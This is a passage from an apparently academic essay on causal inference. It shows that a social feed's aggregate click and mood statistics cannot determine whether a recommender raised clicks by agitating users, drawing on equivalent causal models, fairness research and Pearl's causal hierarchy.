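On the old feed, calm users who don't click make up 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.72 of the total. On the new feed, agitated users who don't click make up 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, and agitated users who click make up 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42. Each of the other five cells contains a single type, with the right share.

The whole rise in clicks comes from the 32% of users in the bottom row. They might be people who follow politics closely. The old feed rarely shows them political stories, while the new one shows them many, which both upset and interest them. They would click on these stories even if something kept them calm, because the equation for clicks, Y = g(A, U), does not include M. So again E[Y(1,M(0))] is 0.50, and none of the rise comes through agitation.

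In this version of the model, the new feed agitates everyone who clicks only because of it. Even an observer who could watch each person on both feeds would see the anger and the extra clicks appear in the same people, and might assume that one caused the other.

The hidden common cause also makes it misleading to compare calm users under the two policies. Their click rate doubles from 10% to 20%. In Model 1, this increase is a direct effect of the new policy. In the six-type version of Model 3, nobody who stays calm changes their behaviour, and the rate rises only because the 40% of users who leave the calm group would not have clicked on the old feed.

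### Opposite verdicts

The three models are observationally equivalent with respect to the before-and-after record, meaning they imply the same distribution for it. But the new policy is unacceptable if Model 1 is true and acceptable if Model 2 or 3 is true.

All four exact versions of the rule give these verdicts. Model 1 contains the path A → M → Y. Its controlled direct effect is 0.10 with everyone calm and 0.20 with everyone agitated, both different from the total effect of 0.32. Its indirect effect is positive on both feeds, so a recommender rewarded for clicks would also have an incentive to agitate people. In Models 2 and 3, no causal path leads from agitation to clicks, so fixing agitation at any level leaves the policy's effect at 0.32, and the indirect effect is zero on both feeds.

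A calculation that uses only the record would have the same inputs in all three cases, so it would return the same verdict each time and be wrong in at least one.

A rule that tolerates a small amount of influence through agitation would not help either. Suppose half the users behave as in Model 1 and the other half as in Model 3. The record stays the same, but 10 of the 32 points now come through agitation. Changing the proportions can produce any figure from 0 to 20, so for any threshold in that range, some mixtures comply with the rule and others break it.

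### How realistic are the three models?

Studies of real people offer some support for each model. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) randomly assigned 102 participants to read two negative or two neutral webpages. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood, much as clicking causes agitation in Model 2. All the participants then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose pages with more negative text. Kelly and Sharot concluded that the low mood had caused this choice, as agitation causes clicking in Model 1. In two other studies, they found that people with more symptoms of poor mental health tended to browse more negative pages. The correlations were weak, at about 0.13, but they are what one would expect if a lasting disposition affected both mood and browsing, as in Model 3.

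However, the experiment, like the platform's record, doesn't establish that mood affected what people chose to read next. Kelly and Sharot randomised which pages people read, and the pages changed their mood. Someone who has just read about a disaster may look for more news about it out of curiosity, whatever their mood. The researchers measured mood before the free browsing began, so the browsing can't have caused it, but something like Model 3 could still explain the result.

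Twitter's engagement-based ranking had similar effects to the new policy. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that the ranking raised readers' anger by 0.27 standard deviations across all tweets, and cites Twitter's own randomised tests, in which the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. The researchers point out that a ranking algorithm might select emotional posts because it exploits people's automatic reactions or because people would have chosen such posts themselves. Users placed a low value on the political tweets the algorithm selected, which counts against the second explanation. But people can keep reading posts they don't value for reasons other than anger, such as habit or a wish to keep up with an argument.

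There is also evidence that people can become angrier without using a platform more. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024), adding hostile posts to participants' feeds raised their anger but did not measurably change their number of daily sessions. In a parallel experiment, showing participants fewer such posts lowered their anger by about 5 points, again with no measurable change in sessions. These changes in anger were modest, though, and a feed that agitated an extra 40% of its users might well affect how much they click.

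### Are the figures a special case?

A similar example from research on algorithmic fairness depends on an exact relationship between its variables. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes two causal graphs for a score that predicts an outcome for members of two groups. In the first graph, group membership affects a feature that the designers accept as a legitimate basis for the score, and the score depends only on that feature. In the second, the score depends on group membership itself and on a different feature. Both graphs can generate the same data, but only the second counts as discriminatory under Kilbertus's definition, because its score uses group membership directly. The data match only if the accepted feature always equals the other feature plus a number for the person's group (+1 or −1), and the score always equals the accepted feature.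 Real data would rarely fit these equations exactly.

The platform's record doesn't depend on a relationship of this kind. A coincidence that could help identify the right model would usually be an independence, since a missing arrow in a causal graph often makes two variables independent, at least among people who are alike in some other respect. But agitation and clicking are dependent under each policy, since calm and agitated users click at different rates. Policy and clicking are also dependent given agitation, since the new policy raises the click rate from 10% to 20% among calm users and from 50% to 70% among agitated ones.

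If policy and clicking had been independent given agitation, the platform's record would have passed a joint test of two conditions, that the policy has no direct effect and that the data identify its indirect effect. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) proves that this kind of independence can serve as such a test. The record fails the test, but that doesn't help to choose between the models. In Model 1 it fails only because the policy has a direct effect, whereas in Model 3 there is also a hidden common cause.

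A related check tries to work out which of two variables comes first by adjusting the treatment's effect on each variable for the other. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-generated personal scenarios about policy risks, used this check to test whether the scenarios first made a risk feel closer or first made people more absorbed in the story. The check favoured closeness first, although the paper concedes that the order remains an assumption because it measured both variables at the same time. The check favours neither order in the platform's record. Among users in the same mood, the new policy still raises clicking by 10 or 20 points. Among users with the same clicking behaviour, it still raises agitation by about 24 or 28 points.

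Some researchers fit a model twice, reversing the arrow between M and Y the second time, and keep the version with the larger indirect effect. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) give an example where this method picks the wrong model. The true model has an indirect effect of 0.04, while the false model with the arrow reversed has an indirect effect of 0.65 and fits the data exactly as well. *That’s a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* also warns psychologists against choosing a model by reversing arrows or comparing measures of fit.

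Cintron and Thoemmes also list the five graphs that remain possible after random assignment when all three variables are connected. Three are the graphs of Models 1, 2 and 3. The other two combine a hidden common cause with an arrow from M to Y or from Y to M.

The argument doesn't require calm users who click to make up 8% of the total under both policies, though that match may still look suspicious. Suppose the new row were 0.30, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.42, which makes the click rate on the new feed 52%. Model 1 fits these figures if calm users on the new feed click 25% of the time instead of 20%. Model 2 fits if, on the new feed, 37.5% of those who don't click and about 81% of those who do are agitated. Model 3 fits if 2% of users, taken from those who never click, start clicking on the new feed while staying calm. In Model 1, 18 points of the rise now come through agitation, and in the other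 two models still none do.

Preferring the simplest model doesn't tell us which to choose either, at least if we measure simplicity by the number of adjustable quantities. The record contains six independent proportions, three for each policy, because each row must add up to 1. Model 1 has six probabilities to set, two for agitation and four for clicking. Model 2 also has six, two for clicking and four for agitation. Model 3 has six if we draw its two labels independently, three for each label.

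## Why no statistical test can be right in every case

The platform's figures fit three causal models with different verdicts, so no calculation on those figures can be right about all three. The same problem affects every statistical criterion, meaning any rule whose answer depends only on the before-and-after record. Let R(C) be the record that a causal model C implies, and T(R) the criterion's answer when the record is R. As before, V(C) is the verdict on C. The argument has three premises:

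1. The criterion's answer depends only on the record, so if C is the true model, the answer is T(R(C)).
2. Two admissible models, C₁ and C₂, imply the same record: R(C₁) = R(C₂).
3. The verdicts on the two models differ: V(C₁) ≠ V(C₂).

The first two premises imply that T(R(C₁)) = T(R(C₂)), so the criterion returns the same result whichever model is true. By the third premise, that result is wrong for at least one of them. A criterion that can also return "cannot tell" avoids a false verdict here only by returning "cannot tell" for both models.

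A model is admissible if the analyst has not ruled it out on other grounds, such as knowledge of psychology or of how the recommender works. An analyst who can show that clicking doesn't cause agitation, and that the two have no hidden common cause, has ruled out Models 2 and 3. The analyst can then reach a verdict from the record, but only with this outside knowledge.

The argument applies only to records that models with opposite verdicts could both produce. Some records are enough to determine the verdict. If nobody were ever agitated under either policy, for example, each user's agitation would be the same on both feeds, so the path-specific effect through agitation would be zero in every model that fits the records.

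### Some candidate tests

An analyst might try four statistics on the platform's record. The simplest is the size of the drift, the smallest share of users who would have to change cells to turn the old row of the table into the new one. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log₂(new proportion ÷ old proportion) over users on the new feed and is zero when the two rows match. The third is the change in how accurately one can guess clicks from mood, since Krueger and colleagues worried about recommenders that make their users easier to predict. The fourth is the mutual information between agitation and clicking, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

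| Candidate | Result | Rule | Verdict | Wrong under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of drift | 40% of users | Object to a large drift | Unacceptable | Models 2 and 3 |
| KL divergence, new from old | 0.65 bits | Object to a large divergence | Unacceptable | Models 2 and 3 |
| Accuracy of the best guess | Falls from 82% to 74% | Object to a rise | Acceptable | Model 1 |
| Mutual information | Rises from 0.10 to 0.18 bits | Object to a rise | Unacceptable | Models 2 and 3 |

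Moving a threshold can reverse any of these verdicts, but the new verdict is wrong under the models where the old one was right. Combining the four statistics doesn't help, because the combination is also a function of the record.

A trained classifier is also a fixed function of its input once training is over, even though nobody wrote its rule down and it may have billions of weights. If the input is the record, the output is the same under all three models. If the input is the raw log of individual users, the output may vary from one log to the next, but each log has the same probability under all three models, and so does each output.

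A single statistic can also fail because it leaves out part of the record, which is a less serious problem. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In one model, the university admits 10% of applicants to arts departments and 80% of applicants to science departments, whatever their gender, and 70% of men apply to science against 50% of women. In the other, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap between men and women is 14 percentage points in both models, although the university discriminates directly only in the second. An analyst could tell these two models apart by looking at admission rates within each department. But the platform's three models agree on every cell of its record, so no further breakdown of that record would separate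 them.

### More data leaves the odds unchanged

A statistician would normally choose between two models by their likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other. Bayes' rule gives its effect on belief:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

Suppose the platform logs n users. For user i, it records the policy aᵢ, the mood mᵢ and the clicking behaviour yᵢ. If users respond independently of each other, the probability of the whole log under a model C is the product, over all n users, of

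P(aᵢ) × P(mᵢ, yᵢ | aᵢ, C).

The first factor comes from the coin toss. The second is a cell of the record, which is the same in Models 1, 2 and 3. All the factors in the likelihood ratio therefore cancel, and the ratio is exactly 1. This holds for every possible log, however small or unrepresentative. An analyst who considers only Models 1 and 3 and gives Model 1 a 30% chance before seeing any data should still give it a 30% chance after seeing data from a hundred million users.

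Collecting more data can't settle which model is right, because both models give every cell the same probability and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many users are logged. If the models differed even slightly on one cell, the ratio would tend to move further from 1 as users were added, and a large enough log would settle the question, which is the usual reason for collecting more data.

In practice, an analyst rarely starts with exact figures for each model. If they consider a range of figures for each, the odds might shift as data come in, because they already believed that agitation-driven feeds tend to produce records like this one. The shift depends on that belief and stops once the analyst knows the record.

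We can also calculate how often a test will be right. Let q be the probability that it returns "unacceptable", allowing for chance in the sampling of users and in the test itself. Since the data have the same distribution under Models 1 and 3, q is the same under both. The test is right with probability q if Model 1 is true and 1 − q if Model 3 is true. With even odds between the models, its overall chance of being right is

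½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

So if the two models are equally likely, every test does exactly as well as tossing a coin. If one is likelier, the best policy is to ignore the data and always give that model's verdict. With a 30% chance of Model 1 and a 70% chance of Model 3, always answering "acceptable" is right 70% of the time.

This is an extreme case of a standard result. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses the fact that any test has a worst-case error of at least ½(1 − TV), where TV is measured between the data distributions under the two hypotheses. For the platform's models TV is 0, so the worst-case error is at least one half. TV is 1 if the two hypotheses never produce the same data. According to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional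 Statistics* (2023), this is essentially the only case in which a test can avoid both kinds of error.

### Measuring more variables

The platform could try to do better by also measuring reading time, the wording of each user's posts, or heart rate from a smartwatch. Let the measured variables be X₁, X₂, …, X_k, with agitation (M) as X₁ and clicking (Y) as X₂. The record is now the joint distribution P(x₁, …, x_k | a) under each policy.

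Suppose the new policy changes the share of users who are agitated, and that calm and agitated users click at different rates under the old policy. Then at least two causal models reproduce the whole record exactly. The policy affects clicks through agitation in one of them but not in the other.

**A model with mediated paths.** The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a product of conditional ones:

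P(x₁, …, x_k | a) = P(x₁ | a) × P(x₂ | a, x₁) × … × P(x_k | a, x₁, …, x_{k−1})

Each factor becomes an equation of a structural causal model:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(A, X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

The noise terms Nᵢ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If Xᵢ has finitely many possible values, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch for each value, whose length is that value's conditional probability. The function fᵢ returns the value whose stretch contains Nᵢ. Model 1 uses this construction, with two stretches in each equation. Since each equation reproduces its factor, the equations together reproduce the record.

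The model contains the path A → M → Y, and on the old feed the effect along it is

[P(M=1 | A=1) − P(M=1 | A=0)] × [P(Y=1 | A=0, M=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0, M=0)].

The two conditions above mean that neither bracket is zero. For the platform, the effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, as in Model 1. It stays at 0.16 however many variables the platform adds, because those variables come after clicking in the chain and do not affect it.

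**A model without any.** In the second model, each user has a hidden disposition U that is independent of the coin toss, and every measured variable responds only to the policy and to U:

Xᵢ = gᵢ(A, U), for i = 1, …, k

No measured variable appears in another's equation, so setting a user's agitation from outside would change nothing else, and the effect through agitation is zero.

A suitable U always exists because we can extend each user's two labels in Model 3 to list all k measurements, not just mood and clicking. The model then reproduces the record for the same reason as before.

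Information theorists call the general result the functional representation lemma. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) states that for any random variables X and Y, there is a variable Z independent of X such that Y is a function of X and Z. Here X is the policy, Y is the full list of measurements and Z is the disposition. The paper also shows how to build Z. Each possible list gets its own random waiting time, drawn from the same exponential distribution. We divide each waiting time by the probability of its list under the policy in question and choose the list with the smallest result. Each list is then chosen with exactly its probability under that policy, and one set of waiting times gives a user's response to every policy.

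Li and El Gamal's lemma also limits how many types of disposition the model needs. With two policies and four possible combinations of mood and clicking, eight types are always enough, and the version of Model 3 above used six. Twenty yes-or-no measurements would need at most 2,097,152 types. The model can also handle continuous measurements, such as reading time. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, describes the same result for a very general class of variables under the name "noise outsourcing theorem".

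The construction still works if the platform collects more data or tries more policies. If the platform logs mood every second, each reading is one more measured variable. If it tries ten policies instead of two, each user has ten labels. A variable measured before the coin toss, such as age, can't be an effect of the policy, so it goes first in the chain, with no arrow from A. Both constructions then work within each age group, and the verdicts still differ unless the effects through agitation in different groups happen to cancel out.

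If the extra variables include most of the plausible common causes of agitation and clicking, an analyst may reasonably give a low prior probability to a model in which a hidden disposition fixes each user's every response. That is a judgement about people and feeds, and it can't be derived from the record alone. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) also points out that the analyst needs a valid causal model for every variable added to guard against hidden common causes. Extra measurements help when they come with a defensible assumption, for example that they capture everything that affects both agitation and clicking.

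### Two lenders with the same statistics

Research on algorithmic fairness provides a precedent. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a criterion called equalized odds for scores that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It requires the score to be independent of protected group membership among people with the same outcome. They call a property of a score "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the protected attribute and the score. Equalized odds is oblivious because checking it doesn't require knowing what the score is based on or how its inputs affect one another.

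Hardt and colleagues then showed a limit of all oblivious tests, including their own. They described two scenarios. In both, G is the group and T is the outcome, and each variable is either −1 or 1. T = 1 means the borrower repays.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Group | G is −1 or 1 with equal probability | The same |
| Next variable | T, with P(T=t \| G=g) = 1/(1 + e^(−2gt)) | Wealth X₃, normal with variance 1 and mean g + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), otherwise mean g − 1 |
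| Last variable | Financial activity X₂ = T + normal noise with variance 1 | T, with P(T=t \| X₃=x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2tx)) |
| Best score, R* | G + X₂ | X₃ |
| Best score with equalized odds, R̃ | X₂ | X₃ − G |

In Scenario I, a person's financial activity reflects whether they are the kind of borrower who repays. The lender's most accurate score also adds 1 for members of one group and subtracts 1 for members of the other. It may do this using X₁, a trait such as the language spoken at home, which here always equals group membership, G. Adjusting the score this way seems like "profiling" to Hardt and colleagues. In Scenario II, repayment depends only on wealth, and the most accurate score is wealth itself, which doesn't seem directly discriminatory. Enforcing equalized odds there means adjusting the score by group, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a kind of corrective discrimination.

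Their Proposition 6.1 establishes that the joint distribution of T, G, R* and R̃ is identical in the two scenarios, and that each score is the best of its kind. The proof that the distributions match takes two steps:

1. *The best score has the same distribution within each group.* In Scenario I, R* equals G + T plus noise, so for a person in group g it is normal with mean g + 1 if they repay and g − 1 if they don't. The probabilities of these two cases are exactly those that Scenario II uses to generate wealth.
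2. *The score predicts repayment equally well.* In Scenario I, group membership multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(2g), and financial activity x₂ multiplies them by e^(2x₂). The odds are therefore e^(2(g + x₂)), or e^(2R*), as they are in Scenario II.

In both scenarios, for example, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and a person with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. R̃ equals R* − G in both, so including it does not help distinguish them.

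An oblivious test that finds R* unfair in one scenario must therefore find it unfair in the other. Access to the features hardly helps. Hardt and colleagues show that all three features can appear in one dataset, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and that both causal structures are still possible. To tell the scenarios apart, an auditor would have to know what the columns mean or make assumptions about what causes what.

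Barocas and colleagues define a broader class of "observational" criteria, which may also use the features. In their view, such criteria hide the mechanism behind a disparity. A lower acceptance rate for one group may come from a spiteful decision maker, or from an inequality in society that put the group at a disadvantage before anyone applied. They consider both cases concerning, but the decision maker discriminates only in the first.

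### The causal reply

Hardt, Price and Srebro relied on the reader's intuition that their two scenarios differ in fairness. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, including Hardt, turned this intuition into a definition. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley case, department choice could be a resolving variable. A score has "unresolved discrimination" if the causal graph contains a directed path from the protected attribute to the score that no resolving variable blocks.

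If we accept wealth as a resolving variable, the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination in Scenario I, where it uses group membership directly, but not in Scenario II, where group membership affects it only through wealth. Because the two scenarios have identical joint distributions, Kilbertus and colleagues could prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination. They proved the same for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The definition itself gives opposite verdicts on the two graphs, so the third premise of the argument no longer depends on intuition.

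They also define the reverse case, a proxy, as a variable that the protected attribute influences and that we think should not affect the score, such as a person's name. A score R exhibits no "proxy discrimination" based on a proxy P if P(R | do(P=p)) is the same for every value p, meaning that changing the proxy from outside would not change the distribution of scores. People have to decide whether a variable is resolving, a proxy or neither.

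These concepts correspond to two attitudes towards influence. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the score unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone more benevolent accepts every path except those that run through a proxy. The rule against agitation is benevolent in this sense, with agitation as the proxy. Under a sceptical rule, any rise in clicks would be unacceptable unless it came through an approved variable, such as how well the articles match a user's stated interests. That would shift the burden of proof to the platform, but the verdict would still depend on the causal graph.

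The lending example, unlike the platform's record, relies on exact equations, such as R* = G + X₂. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such equations arise naturally when people design predictors. A score is a formula someone has chosen, so it equals the sum of its parts exactly.

### Learning from past cases

A detector might be able to learn the difference from examples. If a regulator had a file of earlier policy changes, each with its record and labeled with the channel that investigators found, a classifier trained on the file might pick up patterns that no one has thought to look for.

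*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a simpler problem. The researchers trained neural networks to decide from data on two variables, X and Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Each network learned from 15,000 artificial datasets with known answers. When the test data came from the same family of causal models as the training data, most networks made very few mistakes. When the type of causal mechanism was new, they did about as well as a coin toss.

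One of their experiments closely resembles the platform's problem. It used two causal models that produce exactly the same joint distribution, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. A network trained on data from only one of the models learned to output that model's causal direction, which was correct for test data from the same model. A network trained on an equal mixture of data from both was wrong about half the time.

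Montagna and colleagues conclude that the training data act as a prior over causal models. Training on a wider mixture of models cut errors on some tests from about 50% to about 20% where the data could in principle reveal the causal direction. It did not help distinguish models that share a distribution. Their experiments used observational data on two variables, without a randomised policy, but the same reasoning applies to the regulator.

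Suppose the file contains 1,000 earlier cases with the same record as the platform's, and investigators traced the rise in clicks to agitation in 700 of them. The classifier learns to answer "unacceptable" for this record. If the platform resembles the earlier cases, the odds that it uses agitation are now 7 to 3, which may be much better than a guess. But the file has changed only the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio between Models 1 and 3 is still 1. The classifier would also answer "unacceptable" in the 300 cases where agitation was not the channel.

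If the investigators worked out the labels from the records alone, the labels reflect only their assumptions. If they used other evidence, such as further experiments, that evidence distinguished the cases.

### When an imperfect test is still useful

A test that is wrong in some cases can still be useful. If the regulator can carry out 100 full investigations a year, it should start with the kind of record that came from agitation in 70% of past cases rather than 5%. It would then expect to find about 70 offenders instead of 5. Used this way, the test only has to rank cases, and the investigations can correct its mistakes.

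Hardt and colleagues similarly recommend using their own criterion to discover and measure concerns that need further scrutiny. They warn that satisfying or violating it doesn't prove whether a system is fair. They applied it to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, with a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not. That finding justifies an investigation even though it doesn't establish the cause.

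This kind of screening works only if the regulator knows the share of cases with a given record in which agitation was the channel (the base rate), and if that share stays roughly constant. If it fell from 70% to 30%, a classifier that still labeled these cases "unacceptable" would be wrong 70% of the time. The regulator could not detect the change from the records, because they would look the same as before.

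Using the test as the final verdict could change the base rate. If the regulator fined every platform with a suspicious record, a platform that stopped exploiting agitation but kept the same record would still be fined, so it would have no reason to stop. A platform that went on exploiting agitation could escape the fine by changing its figures, for instance by making the same articles slightly less upsetting, until its record resembled records that had mostly come from innocent platforms. A larger share of the platforms with records the regulator considers safe would then be offenders, and a classifier trained on the old file would miss them.

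## What observational data can and cannot identify

Whether the platform's record settles the verdict depends on which causal models the analyst considers possible. Statisticians express this through the concept of identifiability, which Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, defines relative to a class of models. Let 𝓜 be the class of admissible models and R* the record that the platform has collected. The verdict is identifiable if the set

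{V(C) : C is in 𝓜 and R(C) = R*}

contains only one answer. For the platform it contains both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so the verdict is not identifiable in any class that includes Model 1 and either of the others.

Any other causal quantity can take the place of V. The policy's total effect on clicks is identifiable because it is 32 points in all three models and in every other model that fits the record and assigns the policy by coin toss. The effect through agitation on the new feed is not identifiable, because it is 20 points in Model 1 and zero in the other two. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe causal inference as an engine with three inputs: a query, some data and a model that encodes the analyst's assumptions. The verdict is one such query. When the engine can't compute it, the analyst can ask a different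 question, collect a different kind of data or assume more.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

Much of the theory concerns what we can learn about the causal graph from data. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables, including those that hold only conditional on other variables.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, to which we can add numbers. In the first model, X → Z → Y, X is a fair coin toss, Z copies X with an error 10% of the time, and Y copies Z with an error 20% of the time. In the second, X ← Z ← Y, Y is the coin toss, Z copies Y with 20% errors, and X copies Z with 10% errors. Both models give the same joint distribution, and X and Y are independent among cases with the same Z in both. But setting X to 1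 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in the first model, and leaves that probability at 0.5 in the second.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a graphical test for equivalence. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it, two graphs without cycles are Markov equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, like Z in X → Z ← Y, and it is unshielded if no arrow joins those two. An unshielded collider shows up in the data because X and Y can be independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Z. The two copying models have the same connections and no colliders, so they are equivalent.

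The graphs of Models 1 and 2 are equivalent too. Each has an arrow between every pair of A, M and Y. Clicking is a collider in Model 1 (A → Y ← M) and agitation is a collider in Model 2 (A → M ← Y), but an arrow joins the collider's two causes in each case, so neither graph has an unshielded collider. The graphs also imply no independences. If we put no limits on the equations, each graph can produce any joint distribution of the three variables, which is why both models fit the platform's exact figures.

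Model 3 contains a hidden variable, so the criterion doesn't apply to it directly. But it also implies no independences among the measured variables, since U links agitation to clicking.

### What a randomised policy change settles

We can direct the three connections among A, M and Y in six ways without creating a cycle, and all six graphs are equivalent. The coin toss rules out the four with an arrow pointing into A, because neither agitation nor clicking can affect a coin toss that has already happened. Models 1 and 2 remain, along with graphs that include hidden causes.

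Randomly assigning the policy identifies its effects on agitation and clicks, but not whether agitation affects clicking. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that this limitation is normal in studies of mediators because a person's score on the mediator results from their own response to the treatment, so the experimenter usually can't assign it at random.

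*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends Verma and Pearl's criterion to experiments by adding a node for each intervention to the graph. The extended criterion shows which experiments would help distinguish the candidate graphs. Suppose a policy (A) could affect clicks (Y) only through agitation (M). The candidate graphs would be A → M → Y and A → M ← Y. The second has an unshielded collider and implies that the policy has no effect on clicks, so click rates alone would distinguish the graphs. But the platform's policy also changes which articles people see, which adds the arrow A → Y. That arrow shields the collider, so click rates no longer distinguish the graphs.

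### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first concerns observation, such as how often people who take a drug survive. The second concerns intervention, such as how many people would survive if everyone took the drug. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

An invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients develop.

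| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How many patients survive with and without the drug? | 74% of those who take it, 32% of those who don't |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, or if nobody did? | 25% if everyone did, 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | Of those who died untreated, how many would the drug have saved? | About 2% |

In the first row, the drug looks helpful. The second row shows that giving it to everyone would do great harm, and the third suggests that the doctors withheld it from the right people.

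Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lower levels almost never determine the higher ones, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. In their terms, a level "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher level. The second level never collapses to the first. They prove this for models whose variables depend on each other by building a rival model in which a single hidden variable determines everything, much as in Model 3. The third level collapses to the second only in exceptional cases, such as when X is a coin toss and Y always equals X.

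"Almost never" here means with probability zero when a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. If the measured variables have finitely many possible values, a finite list of counterfactual probabilities captures everything a model implies at all three levels. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the set of points where any collapse occurs has zero volume.

A collapse would answer every question at the higher level, so its absence means only that some question remains open. We can still compute the total effect of a randomised policy, a second-level quantity, from the record. We needed the three models to show that the verdict is among the open questions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of their field studies which assumptions make causal conclusions possible.

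*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on volume, which avoids the objection that zero volume proves little because nature doesn't draw causal models at random. In the paper, a hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests becomes certain to accept it as data accumulate when it is true, while the risk of accepting it when it is false stays below a fixed bound. If a verifiable hypothesis holds for one set of distributions, it must also hold for all sets close enough to that one, because otherwise the data could never rule out a nearby set for which it fails.

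Ibeling and Icard proved that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set. Such a set consists of countably many pieces. For each piece, every region, however small, contains a smaller region that the piece misses completely. An arbitrarily small change can therefore take any case out of the set. So no assumption strong enough to let us infer every counterfactual from experiments can be verified, even by someone who could run every conceivable experiment. The theorem holds even if we know the time order of all the variables.

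The platform's record covers the first level and a small part of the second, because it contains the effects of one intervention, do(A=a). The three models' predictions differ for another intervention, do(A=1, M=0). If the platform could use the new feed and keep everyone calm, the click rate would be 20% in Model 1 and 50% in Models 2 and 3. The controlled-effect rule requires only second-level figures like these. The path-specific and incentive rules require quantities such as Y(1,M(0)), which is whether a user would click on the new feed if their mood were what it would have been on the old one. These quantities belong to the third level, where two models can give different answers even if they predict the same results for every experiment.

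### Timing and hidden common causes

Further assumptions can make the verdict identifiable by ruling out some models. Two of the most common assumptions are about the order of events and the absence of hidden common causes.

| Assumption | Models it rules out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation came before the click | 2 | Still open |
| Agitation came after the click | 1 | Acceptable |
| No hidden common causes | 3 | Still open |
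| Agitation came first, and no hidden common causes | 2 and 3 | Unacceptable |

Timing alone can rule out that the platform got users to click by agitating them, but can't confirm that it did. If users always became agitated after clicking, their agitation can't have caused the clicks, whatever hidden dispositions they have. If they became agitated first, Model 3 is still possible, because a hidden disposition could have caused both the agitation and the later click.

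To justify an assumption about timing, the platform would need to know when people became agitated. It has the time of every click, but a survey at the end of a visit won't show when a mood began. A heart-rate sensor might, although someone can read a headline, get angry and decide to click within the same second. Visits with many clicks are even harder to analyze. Kelly and Sharot's experiment suggested that browsing affects mood and that mood may affect further browsing. If both happen within one visit, the analyst needs a separate variable for each moment instead of one figure for the whole visit.

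The assumption of no hidden common causes is harder to defend. Researchers who study mediators usually make it as part of a condition called sequential ignorability, which *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data* splits in two. The first part holds whenever the treatment is random. The second, in the notation of the running case, is

Y(a′,m) is independent of M(a), given A = a and X = x,

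where X stands for everything the researchers measured before the treatment. In words, among people on the same feed with the same measured background, whether someone becomes agitated has nothing to do with how likely they would be to click in a given mood. The paper describes this second part as an "unfalsifiable assertion" in the case of JOBS II, a study in which the mediator was people's confidence in their ability to look for work.

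Even if a platform has years of data on each user, the assertion may not be safe, because a person's history on the old feed may not reveal how they would respond to the new one. In the six-type version of Model 3, 32% of users become agitated and click on the new feed, while another 32% stay calm and never click. Both groups were calm and didn't click on the old feed, so an analyst who had watched them there for years might have seen no difference between them.

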